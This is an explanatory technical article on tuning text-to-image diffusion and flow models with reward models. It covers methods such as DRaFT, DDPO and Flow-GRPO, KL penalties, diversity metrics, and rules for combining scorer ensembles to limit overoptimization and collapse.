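# Reward Model Ensembles and Multi-Reward Training Against Collapse in Image Generators

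## What are image scorers, and what happens when a generator is trained on one?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train it on a very large collection of captioned images so that it learns to make similar pictures. They then tune it to make pictures closer to what people want, such as ones that match the prompt better, look more pleasing, or show hands with five fingers. People cannot judge every picture made during tuning, so a second model, called a scorer or reward model, does it. The scorer takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number. Tuning shifts the generator towards pictures with higher numbers.

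A scorer only approximates human judgement. A generator that trains on one for long enough tends to produce images that score well without being better, which is called exploitation, reward hacking or overoptimization. Its images also tend to become more alike, which is called collapse. A common response to both problems is to train on an ensemble, a set of scorers whose outputs together form the training signal.

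### How a generator makes an image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, which make a picture by removing noise in steps. *DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. An autoencoder compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, and a text encoder converts the prompt into another array. Training mixes a random amount of noise into the latent, and the network learns to predict that noise, or an equivalent quantity, from the noisy latent, the prompt and the noise level. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. The autoencoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

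In flow matching, the training input lies on a straight line between the image x₀ and the noise x₁, given by x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, and the network learns the velocity x₁ − x₀. Generation follows that velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single update formula covers diffusion and this kind of flow, so tuning methods carry over from one to the other. In practice, however, the classic diffusion sampler draws fresh noise at every step, while the standard flow sampler is deterministic, so the prompt and starting noise determine the picture.

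### Two ways to tune it on a reward

One way to train a generator on a scorer is to pass the scorer's gradient back into the generator. Most scorers are neural networks, so a program can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score, then carry that calculation back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, a method of this kind that goes back through the whole sampling run. This takes a lot of computing resources, so a variant called DRaFT-K goes back through only the last K steps. According to *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), a practical handbook, going back through only one step makes substantially better use of each sample.

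*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReFL, an earlier relative of DRaFT. The paper examined how a scorer rates half-finished pictures during a 40-step run. Every picture scored low up to step 15, and the scores separated good pictures from bad ones only after about step 30. ReFL therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished image directly from there, scores it, and passes the gradient back through that one step. Always using the last step made training unstable. ReFL also keeps the original training loss, to slow overfitting.

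Gradient methods need a differentiable scorer, and following the gradient is a very precise way to find that scorer's weak spots. The DRaFT paper used the same method to make adversarial examples, steering images for the prompts "bear", "dog" and "mouse" towards a classifier's "cat" category.

The other way, policy-gradient reinforcement learning, needs only the scorer's number. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the step count and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward comes only at the end, when the scorer rates the finished image. Training then makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Because no gradient passes through the scorer, it can be anything that produces a number, such as an object detector or a count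 of misspelled letters.

"High-scoring" has to mean high compared with other images for the same prompt, since some prompts score better than others whatever the generator does. DDPO therefore keeps reward statistics for each prompt. That works with 45 prompts but not with 100,000, where each prompt comes up about five times in the whole run. *PRDP* (2024), which proposed a competing method, found that DDPO failed to raise the reward stably at the larger scale, and that DDPO without the per-prompt statistics became unstable even on 45 prompts.

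Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came to image generation from language models, gets its baseline from the images at hand. For each prompt the generator makes a group of G images, and each image i receives an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

An update then raises the probability of the denoising steps behind images with positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move any step's probability. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to flow models. A deterministic sampler has no step probabilities to adjust, so Flow-GRPO adds noise at every step and corrects the drift to keep the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. It also trains on rough 10-step images, which sped up training more than fourfold, and returns to the full 40 steps for use. DanceGRPO does much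 the same for both diffusion and flow models. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports "explosive growth" in work around Flow-GRPO since mid-2025.

The advantage formula compares each image only with the others in its group, so training still makes the best image in a poor group more likely. The formula also divides by the spread of the scores. When a group's images have become nearly alike, this magnifies the small differences that remain, some of which will be noise in the scorer.

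### The KL penalty and what β does

Nothing so far keeps the tuned generator near where it started. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a cost on the distance between the tuned generator's output distribution p and that of the reference model, p_ref, which is normally the generator before tuning. Training then maximizes

E[R(x)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where R(x) is the score of image x and β sets the strength of the penalty. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give the best possible solution, which holds separately for each prompt:

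p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The KL distance is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p = p* maximizes the objective.

The ideal tuned generator makes the same images as the reference model in different proportions. An image that the reference model never makes stays impossible, and every other image gains or loses probability according to its score. A smaller β makes these changes larger. If the reference model makes two images equally often and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. A very large β leaves the generator almost unchanged. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as β goes to zero,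 all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring image, provided there is only one. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, so a value that lets a scorer running from 1 to 10 change the generator substantially would give almost no influence to one whose outputs all lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

Real training only approximates this. The KL distance between finished images is intractable to compute, so Flow-GRPO instead penalizes each denoising step by the squared difference between the tuned and reference models' velocities. A lemma in *PRDP* shows that the KL distance over whole denoising paths is at least as large as the distance between finished images, so a penalty on paths is stricter.

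Developers disagree about whether the penalty is needed. Xue and colleagues leave it out by default because they saw minimal differences in performance without it. For Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two families of generators, they report only preference scores, a text-alignment score and an object test, none of which would detect a loss of variety.

### What the scorers are

Most scorers derive from CLIP, which has an image network and a text network trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. CLIPScore uses CLIP unchanged and measures the similarity between the image and text embeddings. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's image features that rates how good a picture looks from 1 to 10, without using the prompt.

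The preference scorers learn from people's choices between images. Given a prompt and two images, x_w, which a person preferred, and x_l, which the person did not, training minimizes

−log σ(f(x_w) − f(x_l))

where f is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the absolute level of a preference score carries no meaning. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. Annotators rated the images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. The choices behind PickScore came from a web application, Pick-a-Pic, whose users pick the better of two generated images. It has collected more than half a million images, according to *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024).

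The remaining scorers check facts about the picture. The reward built on GenEval, a test of composition, uses an object detector. For a prompt that specifies N objects, Liu, Liu and colleagues set the reward to 1 minus the miscount as a fraction of N. For colours and positions, they give part of the reward for the right objects and the rest for the right colour or position. Question-answering scorers use a vision-language model to answer questions about the image. In TIFA, a language model writes several questions based on the prompt ("Is there a dog?", "Is the dog brown?"), and the score is the share answered correctly. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and the score is the probability of "yes".

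| Scorer | Input | Backbone | Training data | Meant to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Image only | Small network on CLIP image features | People's ratings of how images look | Visual appeal |
| CLIPScore | Image and prompt | CLIP, unchanged | Images with captions, no preferences | Match with the prompt |
| ImageReward | Image and prompt | BLIP, an image-and-text model | 136,892 compared pairs for 8,878 prompts | Overall preference |
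| PickScore | Image and prompt | CLIP, fine-tuned | Choices by Pick-a-Pic users | Overall preference |
| HPSv2 | Image and prompt | CLIP, fine-tuned | Human Preference Dataset v2, about 100,000 prompts | Overall preference |
| HPSv3 | Image and prompt | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | HPDv3, images from older and newer generators | Overall preference |
| GenEval reward | Image and a list of required objects | Object detector | Detection data, no preferences | Counts, colours, positions |
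| TIFA, VQAScore | Image and prompt | Vision-language model | Question-answering data, no preferences | Match with the prompt |

On pairs that people had judged, ImageReward picked the preferred image 65.1% of the time, the LAION predictor 57.4% and CLIPScore 54.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on this task is limited because people often disagree about which image is better. The researchers agreed with one another on 71.2% of pairs, and the annotators on 65.3%. Newer scorers do better. *HPSv3* (2025) reports accuracies of 72.8%, 85.4% and 76.9% on three test sets, and *HPSv3++* (2026) reports 86.7% on the third for its successor. HPSv3++ adds 212,000 preference pairs with separate labels for following the prompt and for looks.

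A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it holds up in training, because the generator's images change as it trains. *HPSv3++* tracked HPSv3's scores while a generator trained with reinforcement learning. The spread of those scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as the images grew more similar, so HPSv3 separated good images from bad ones less clearly. To counter this, the paper's new scorer takes the stage of training as an extra input.

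### Exploitation and collapse are different failures

The supplement to *PRDP* includes an early demonstration of exploitation. The experiment tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score alone, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. It used DDPO, which has no KL penalty, and PRDP with three strengths of KL penalty. HPSv2 and PickScore were held out of training and served only to evaluate the results.

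| Generator | Aesthetic score (trained on) | HPSv2 (held out) | PickScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, untuned | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no KL penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO brought the aesthetic score close to the top of its scale while both held-out scores fell. These held-out scorers use a narrow range, so even small drops can matter. Xue and colleagues found, on other prompts, that a Pick-a-Pic preference score separates Stable Diffusion v1.4 from the far stronger FLUX by only 0.022, and DDPO lost 0.017 here. Training with a strong penalty avoided these drops and still raised the aesthetic score by almost two points. At β = 1, PickScore ended above its starting value and HPSv2 below, so whether that run counts as exploitation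 depends on which scorer one trusts.

The DDPO example also involves collapse, since the generator had stopped following the prompt and made similar images for every animal. The aesthetic predictor takes only the image as input, so the generator loses no reward for an attractive image of no particular subject.

The experiments in Flow-GRPO separate the two failures. Liu, Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching generator, on one reward at a time, then used held-out scorers to rate its images for a separate set of prompts. Training on the GenEval reward without a KL penalty raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%, but DeQA, a scorer of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44. This is exploitation, because the images usually had the right objects in the right places but were worse as pictures. With the penalty, accuracy still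 reached 95%, while DeQA fell only to 4.01 and ImageReward rose to 1.03.

Training on PickScore without the penalty improved every number in the table. ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.24, the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 6.15, and DeQA from 4.07 to 4.16. But the generator's pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. No scorer that looks at one image at a time can detect this collapse, because each image may be excellent on its own. Liu, Liu and colleagues also caution that PickScore probably overlaps with the scorers that judged the result, so some exploitation could have gone unnoticed too.

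They also conclude, largely from side-by-side sample images, that the KL penalty prevents this collapse. Liu, Li and colleagues measured variety with the same generator and scorer. On their main measure, the untuned generator scored 0.647, GRPO without a penalty 0.376, and GRPO with a penalty 0.401. The two groups may have used different values of β, which would explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a penalty can visibly improve the samples while most of the loss in variety remains.

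### How to measure variety

The most common measure is the mean pairwise distance. A program makes n images for one prompt, runs each through a network that turns it into a list of features, and averages the distance over all pairs. Liu, Li and colleagues do this with 40 images for each of 40 prompts. The choice of features decides what counts as a difference:

- LPIPS compares the internal activations of an image-recognition network position by position. It responds to texture and placement, so the same dog moved a little to the left can register as a new picture.
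- DINO features come from a network trained on unlabelled images, and they follow objects and layout. That training deliberately teaches the network to disregard changes of colour, so a drift towards one palette may barely show.
- CLIP features follow subject matter and can overlook differences of pose or composition that a viewer would notice at once.
- DreamSim joins features from DINO and two versions of CLIP and adjusts them to people's judgements of similarity. It is probably the best match to what a viewer would call "the same picture again", though it inherits whatever those judgements left out.

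An average also hides how the images are grouped. Suppose 40 images form two groups of 20 near-copies, and the groups have nothing in common. Their mean pairwise distance is the same as for 40 images that all differ from one another by about half the distance between the two groups. Most people would call the second set far more varied.

The Vendi score can distinguish these sets. It divides the table of pairwise similarities between all n images by n, takes the eigenvalues λ of the result, and computes exp(−Σ λ·ln λ). This gives an effective number of distinct images, from 1 when all are identical to n when every pair has zero similarity. With cosine similarity, the set with two groups of near-copies scores 2 and the evenly spread set scores about 12.5. Like the mean distance, the score depends on the features. It also depends on the number of images, so only scores from samples of the same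 size are comparable.

Diversity scores also depend on whether the images come from one prompt or many. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 on PickScore with GRPO cut its Vendi score from 79 to 37. Forty images cannot score above 40, so the 79 must pool several prompts, which mixes variety within a prompt with variety between prompts. The per-prompt mean distance, by contrast, can miss similarities between prompts. For example, a generator may give every subject the same golden light while the images for any one prompt still differ in pose and background.

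All of these measures reward bad images, because pictures full of noise or broken anatomy lie far from one another. A generator whose images are getting worse can therefore appear to gain variety. When Liu, Li and colleagues added DreamSim distance to the training reward, low-quality outliers received inflated diversity bonuses, so the researchers had to cap the bonus. They also report recall, the share of the reference model's range of images that the tuned generator still covers. Recall gives no credit for images far outside that range, but it also ignores worthwhile novelty. The untuned model scores the maximum of 1 by construction.

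## How are several scorers combined into one reward?

A training method such as GRPO needs a single number for each image, so a developer with four scorers has to combine their scores. Averaging is the obvious method, but it is complicated by the scorers' very different scales. The LAION aesthetic predictor runs from 1 to 10, while CLIPScore is usually between 0.2 and 0.5. Even the same scorer can be reported on different scales. Some papers give an untuned generator a PickScore of about 0.22 and others about 22. *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the larger figure by 26 to bring it close to 1.

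### Why a plain sum favours one scorer

GRPO subtracts the mean score of each group of images generated for the same prompt, so adding 100 to all of one scorer's scores would change nothing. A scorer's influence depends on how much its scores vary within the group. Suppose two uncorrelated scorers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 on a group. The sum of their scores has a correlation of 0.995 with the first scorer and 0.10 with the second, so training on the sum is very nearly the same as training on the first scorer alone.

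Developers can combine several scorers into one reward by giving each a fixed weight and adding them up, R = w₁·R₁ + … + wₙ·Rₙ. *ReNO* (2024) combines HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore, though it adjusts the starting noise of a single image instead of training the generator. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) also uses a weighted sum as its objective, minus a penalty that keeps the noise from drifting too far.

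When rewards are added with equal weights, their scales determine how much each one affects the total. Lyu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write a given text in a given colour. Their baseline added three rewards with equal weights: text accuracy, a vision-language model's probability that the colour was right, and PickScore divided by 26. Text accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.94 and the colour score from 0.81 to 0.95, but PickScore rose only from 22.24 to 22.59. After the division, a one-point gain in PickScore adds less than 0.04 to the sum, about as much as a gain of 4 percentage points in text accuracy.

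In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a four-step version of the same generator on the unweighted sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. All five methods that compare images within a group lowered CLIPScore, even though it was part of the reward. Two methods that follow the gradient of the same sum raised CLIPScore to about 0.32. So the training method also affects which scores rise, and weights that suit one method may not suit another.

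In their video experiments, the same researchers rescaled two of the four reward terms but left the other two, both based on HPSv3, in raw units. The result was more lopsided, with the HPSv3 terms making up 96% of the total reward. That figure probably overstates their influence, since a large term that barely varies within a group has little effect on training. Still, leaving some terms unscaled can easily turn a four-part reward into mostly one scorer.

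### Z-scores and ranks

The usual way to put scorers on a common scale is to convert each one's output to a z-score, z = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are that scorer's mean and standard deviation over some set of images. A z-score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the mean for every scorer.

A z-score depends on which images are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. A fixed reference set keeps the meaning of a z-score constant during training, but the spread of the scores changes as the generator does, so scorers that started out balanced can become unbalanced. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, recalculate the statistics over each training batch. Their reward has three main terms: a preference score, the share of requested content that appears in the image, and the share of the prompt's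 restrictions that the image respects. They give each z-score a weight of 1 and report that this works across two generators and two preference scorers. The restrictions count only for prompts that call for strict adherence, because a user who asks for "a country road in an Impressionist style" is open to additions.

A batch covers many prompts, so σ includes differences between prompts as well as between images for one prompt. If a scorer rates all portraits high and all street scenes low, its σ will be large, and dividing by σ will shrink the difference between its scores for two portraits.

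Developers can instead have each scorer rank the images in a group, then average each image's ranks. This limits the effect of outliers, since a wildly inflated score can only earn first place. But ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a difference of 0.001 between two images counts as much as a difference of 3. Even when the images in a group have become nearly identical, ranks still spread them from first to last.

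### Normalizing before or after adding

GRPO already normalizes the rewards within each group. With several scorers, a developer can add the scores and then normalize the total, or normalize each scorer separately and then add. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue for the second order. For image i and scorer k, their method computes

A_i = Σ_k w_k·(R_k,i − mean(R_k)) / std(R_k)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. It then normalizes these advantages once more over the whole batch, so that adding more scorers doesn't make the updates larger.

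Their motivating example has two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and groups of two outputs. In one group, the better output meets one criterion, so the totals are 0 and 1; in another, it meets both, so the totals are 0 and 2. Normalizing the totals gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, which hides the difference. Normalizing each reward before adding gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves more generally that if normalization comes after adding, different trade-offs with the same total always get the same advantage.

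Within a single group, the GDPO formula is still a weighted sum of the scores, with weights of w_k/std(R_k) instead of w_k. Some trade-offs still come out equal, though not the same ones as under the plain sum, and the weights now change from group to group. Two exactly opposed scorers still cancel when their weights are equal. Liu, Dong and colleagues cite rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) on three outputs as a case where their method keeps a signal, but the z-scores of these two reward sets are exact negatives of each other, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

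The more practical benefit of normalizing each reward separately is that it avoids dividing by a very small standard deviation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, and dividing by its small standard deviation amplifies noise. For example, if two scorers each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.98, their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so a chance difference of 0.2 is scaled up to 1. With separate normalization, each scorer is divided by its own standard deviation of 1.

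Image researchers used this order before it had a name. In 2025, Xue and colleagues added up separately normalized advantages because their scorers worked on different scales. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) does the same with six rewards for a video generator. GDPO's experiments are on language models, so the most direct evidence for images comes from Lyu and colleagues. Their full method, which normalizes each reward separately, reached a PickScore of 23.31, compared with 22.59 for the plain sum. Its colour score was also slightly higher, but its text accuracy was slightly lower (0.938 against 0.943).

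That method also generates images in a branching tree, which complicates the comparison, but branching alone had only a modest effect on PickScore. Larger updates can't explain the gain either, because Lyu and colleagues divide the sum of their three z-scores by three, which gives it a spread of at most 1, while the plain sum's advantages always have a spread of exactly 1. When they dropped the division, all three rewards rose further, but larger updates may well be part of the reason for that increase.

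With separate normalization, when a scorer barely distinguishes the images in a group, its noise counts as much as a real difference on another scorer. Ban and colleagues' batch statistics are less prone to this problem.

### When weights are not enough

Even when rewards share a common scale, weighting them may not produce the intended priorities. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to raise than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one almost regardless of the weights. They therefore set the easy reward to zero unless the harder one is above a threshold.

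Ban and colleagues use a related device against exploitation. After a first round of training on FLUX.2 they looked through failed images and found two recurring problems, garbled text that nobody had asked for and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style. They built a detector for each. When a detector fires, the image loses any positive preference score, and a negative score stays as it is:

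z' = z − v·max(z, 0)

Here v is 1 if a detector fires and 0 otherwise. An image gets no extra reward for avoiding the problem, so training doesn't push the generator to collect points from the detectors. With PickScore as the preference term, the generator trained with the veto beat untuned FLUX.2 in 57% of comparisons judged by a language model, against 42% when the detectors' verdicts were added to the sum as a fourth term instead. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap was also large with the researchers' own preference scorer (63% against 53%). In a weighted sum, a high score on one term can always offset a failure on another, and the veto prevents this for failures the developer already knows about.

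### The constant that preference training leaves open

Scorers trained on comparisons have a further problem that fixed scaling can't solve, because their loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?* that if r(x, y) is a trained scorer for prompt x and output y, then r(x, y) + C(x) has exactly the same loss for any function C of the prompt. Training therefore doesn't determine C, and two scorers in an ensemble can end up with quite different ones.

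The constants are harmless when the scores are averaged, because they add the same amount to every image for a prompt and GRPO subtracts it again. But they can change which image ranks higher when the minimum score is used. Suppose copy 1 of a scorer gives images P and Q scores of 2 and 1, and copy 2 gives them 0 and 1.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 |
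| Copy 2 with 5 added | 5 | 6 |
| New minimum | 2 | 1 |

Q has the higher minimum at first. Adding 5 to all of copy 2's scores for this prompt leaves its training loss unchanged but gives P the higher minimum. Copy 2 then has no influence, because copy 1's score is always lower. A median has the same weakness, because if three copies have widely separated constants, the median is just the score from the copy with the middle constant.

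These constants also distort a penalty on disagreement. Before the change, the copies agree about Q and differ by 2 about P. Afterwards, they differ by 5 about Q and by 3 about P, so the penalty becomes larger for Q than for P. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a scorer's uncertainty, warns that these constants can inflate the standard deviation across an ensemble and that developers often overlook them.

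Eisenstein and colleagues remove most of the freedom during training by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ the other. This pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. A developer who can't retrain the scorers can subtract each scorer's mean over the group of images for a prompt, which eliminates C(x) entirely. In the example, P and Q are then tied, and the comparisons used to train the copies give no reason to rank either one higher. The minimum is now an image's worst score relative to its group, so a poor image can still score well if the rest of its group is worse.

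Computing z-scores over a whole batch does not help, since it subtracts the same number for every prompt. If all the images for a prompt have preference scores below the batch average, Ban and colleagues' veto has no effect on them, because there is no positive score to cancel.

Scorers trained on ratings of individual images, such as the LAION aesthetic predictor, produce scores with a meaningful absolute level. These scores still need rescaling before they can be combined with a preference scorer's in one reward.

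### Average, worst case and uncertainty penalty

Once the scores are comparable, the question is how cautious the combination should be. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, set out three rules that most later work uses. They trained language models with five copies of one scorer. All five learned from the same data with the same settings and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. For an output with scores R₁, …, R_k, the rules are:

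- **Average:** R̄ = (1/k)·Σ R_i
- **Worst-case reward:** min R_i
- **Uncertainty-penalized reward:** R̄ − λ·(1/k)·Σ (R_i − R̄)²

Averaging reduces the effect of one scorer's error but doesn't remove it. If one of five copies of a reward model overrates an image by 5 points, the average still rises by 1 point, and a generator can keep increasing its reward for as long as it can raise that copy's score.

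The minimum score does not overrate an image as long as at least one ensemble member doesn't, and it has no setting to tune. However, a single member can give a good image a low reward by underrating it, and each extra member can only lower the result. With five members whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. A constant gap would not matter, but the gap is larger for unusual images, where the members are least reliable. The minimum therefore tends to favour familiar-looking images over unfamiliar ones, even when the unfamiliar ones are good.

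The uncertainty penalty falls between the two, and λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best when picking the highest-scoring of many samples. That value doesn't automatically transfer to other scorers, because variance is in squared units. Doubling every score doubles the average but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same balance. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the standard deviation instead.

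Papers also differ on whether they divide by k or k − 1 when computing the variance. For four members, dividing by k − 1 makes the variance a third larger, which is enough to matter when comparing values of λ.

### One formula for all three

Coste and colleagues present the rules as separate heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single expression. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language-model counterpart of the tuning described here.) They treat the reward of an output as uncertain, with a probability distribution p(r) that the ensemble's scores represent. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays for moving away from p:

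r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) }

A large β heavily penalizes moving away from p, so Q stays close to p, while a small β lets the adversary put nearly all the probability on the lowest rewards.

The solution uses the same rearrangement as the KL penalty in the previous section. Let M = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define Q*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/M, which is p tilted towards low rewards. Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and multiplying by β gives

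E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) = β·KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β·log M

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and its smallest value is zero, at Q = Q*. The adversary therefore picks Q*, and what remains is

r̃ = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For an ensemble of k scorers, the expectation is the average of exp(−R_i/β) over the members. The three rules follow from it:

- As β grows, exp(−r/β) approaches 1 − r/β, and r̃ approaches the average.
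- As β shrinks, the member with the lowest score dominates the sum. The result is never more than β·log k above the minimum, so it approaches the minimum.
- If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β). This is the uncertainty-penalized reward with λ = 1/(2β).

If this β is also the strength of the KL penalty on the generator, training on scorer i alone would ideally multiply the reference model's probability for an image by exp(R_i/β), before rescaling. Training on the average of the scorers multiplies it by the geometric mean of those factors, while training on r̃ multiplies it by their harmonic mean, which a single small factor can pull down much further.

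Hahami and colleagues set the two βs equal so that λ needs no tuning, but they acknowledge that the βs control different things and need not match. Coste and colleagues, for example, avoided overoptimization with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the formula would give λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best for their sample selection. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated scorers.

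The derivation also doesn't prove that caution is right, because it assumes an adversary. The same paper shows that a Bayesian treatment without one leads to +β·log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain outputs. The argument for caution is that a generator in training behaves rather like an adversary, since training pushes it toward outputs the scorers overrate.

The other difficulty is that p is unknown. A developer has only a handful of scores for each image, so any estimate of their variance is very rough. For normally distributed scores, the estimate's relative error is √(2/(k − 1)), which is about 71% with five members and 47% with ten. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. Multiplying such an estimate by a large λ can add enough noise to obscure the average.

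Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance version as the default, because the exact formula depends on finer details of the distribution, which a small ensemble estimates even less accurately than the variance. They also show that the variance version breaks down at small β, where it can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble, which no weighted average of the members' scores could do.

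### Three images and four scorers

In this illustrative example, four scorers give z-scores to three images. Image A is sound and gets 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Image B exploits an error in one scorer and gets 3.0, 1.0, 1.2 and −0.8. Image C exploits an error that all four share and gets 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0. The variances here divide by k − 1.

| Rule | A (sound) | B (exploits one) | C (exploits all) |
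|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.85 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Median | 0.85 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | −0.80 | 1.90 |
| Average − 0.5 × variance | 0.84 | −0.11 | 2.00 |
| Unifying formula, β = 1 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| Average − 5 × variance | 0.77 | −10.97 | 1.97 |
| Unifying formula, β = 0.1 | 0.79 | −0.66 | 1.98 |

The average ranks B above A because the inflated 3.0 outweighs the −0.8. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank A above B. The penalty doesn't need careful tuning here, since any λ above about 0.10 is enough. The unifying formula ranks A above B for any β below about 3.5.

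The median fails here, although it is often a good defence against outliers. B beats A on three of the four scorers, twice by a small margin, and the median doesn't reflect how badly B does on the fourth. Adding up ranks fails for the same reason. If first place among the three images earns 3 points, second 2 and third 1, A gets 5 points, B gets 8 and C gets 11.

The last two rows show how the variance version breaks down at small β. Both rows correspond to β = 0.1, but the variance version gives B a reward of −10.97 even though its lowest score is −0.80. In a GRPO group, such a value would inflate the standard deviation and shrink the differences between the other images' normalized rewards.

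Every rule ranks C first. The scorers all give it almost the same high score, so taking the minimum barely lowers its reward and a variance penalty subtracts almost nothing. Any other way of combining these four numbers would also rank C first, unless it sometimes gave a lower reward to an image that scores higher on every scorer.

### Two meanings of disagreement

How to interpret image B's scores depends on what the four scorers are, which the example doesn't specify. If they are retrained copies, like those of Coste and colleagues, they were all trained to predict the same thing from the same data, so at most one of the scores 3.0 and −0.8 can be close to right. The spread then reflects what *RewardUQ* calls epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data. Lowering the reward makes sense in this case because the scores don't reliably show how good the image is.

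Now suppose the scorers are an aesthetic predictor, two preference scorers and a text-alignment scorer. If B is a beautiful picture of the wrong subject, the scores of 3.0 and −0.8 may both be correct, and more training data would not bring them together. Ban and colleagues chose their three terms because they measure different things, and scorers that always agreed would be redundant.

The unifying formula doesn't obviously apply to scorers that measure different qualities, such as aesthetics and alignment, because it assumes that all the scores estimate a single unknown reward. Taking the minimum score still makes sense, but it now means rating an image by its weakest quality. Whether a developer wants that depends on their priorities and on how the scores are scaled, since the scaling determines which aesthetic score counts as equal to a given alignment score.

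The variance penalty is harder to defend when the scorers measure different things, because it can lower an image's reward for being better. If one image scores 1 on all four scorers and another scores 5 on the first and 1 on the rest, the second is at least as good on every scorer. But its average is 2 and its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its reward is 0, while the first image's is 1. If the scorers are copies, the 5 is suspicious and the penalty is reasonable. If the first scorer measures beauty and the others measure accuracy, the penalty gives the lower reward to the more beautiful of two equally accurate images. The average, the minimum and the exact form of the unifying formula avoid this problem, since none of them goes down when one score goes up.

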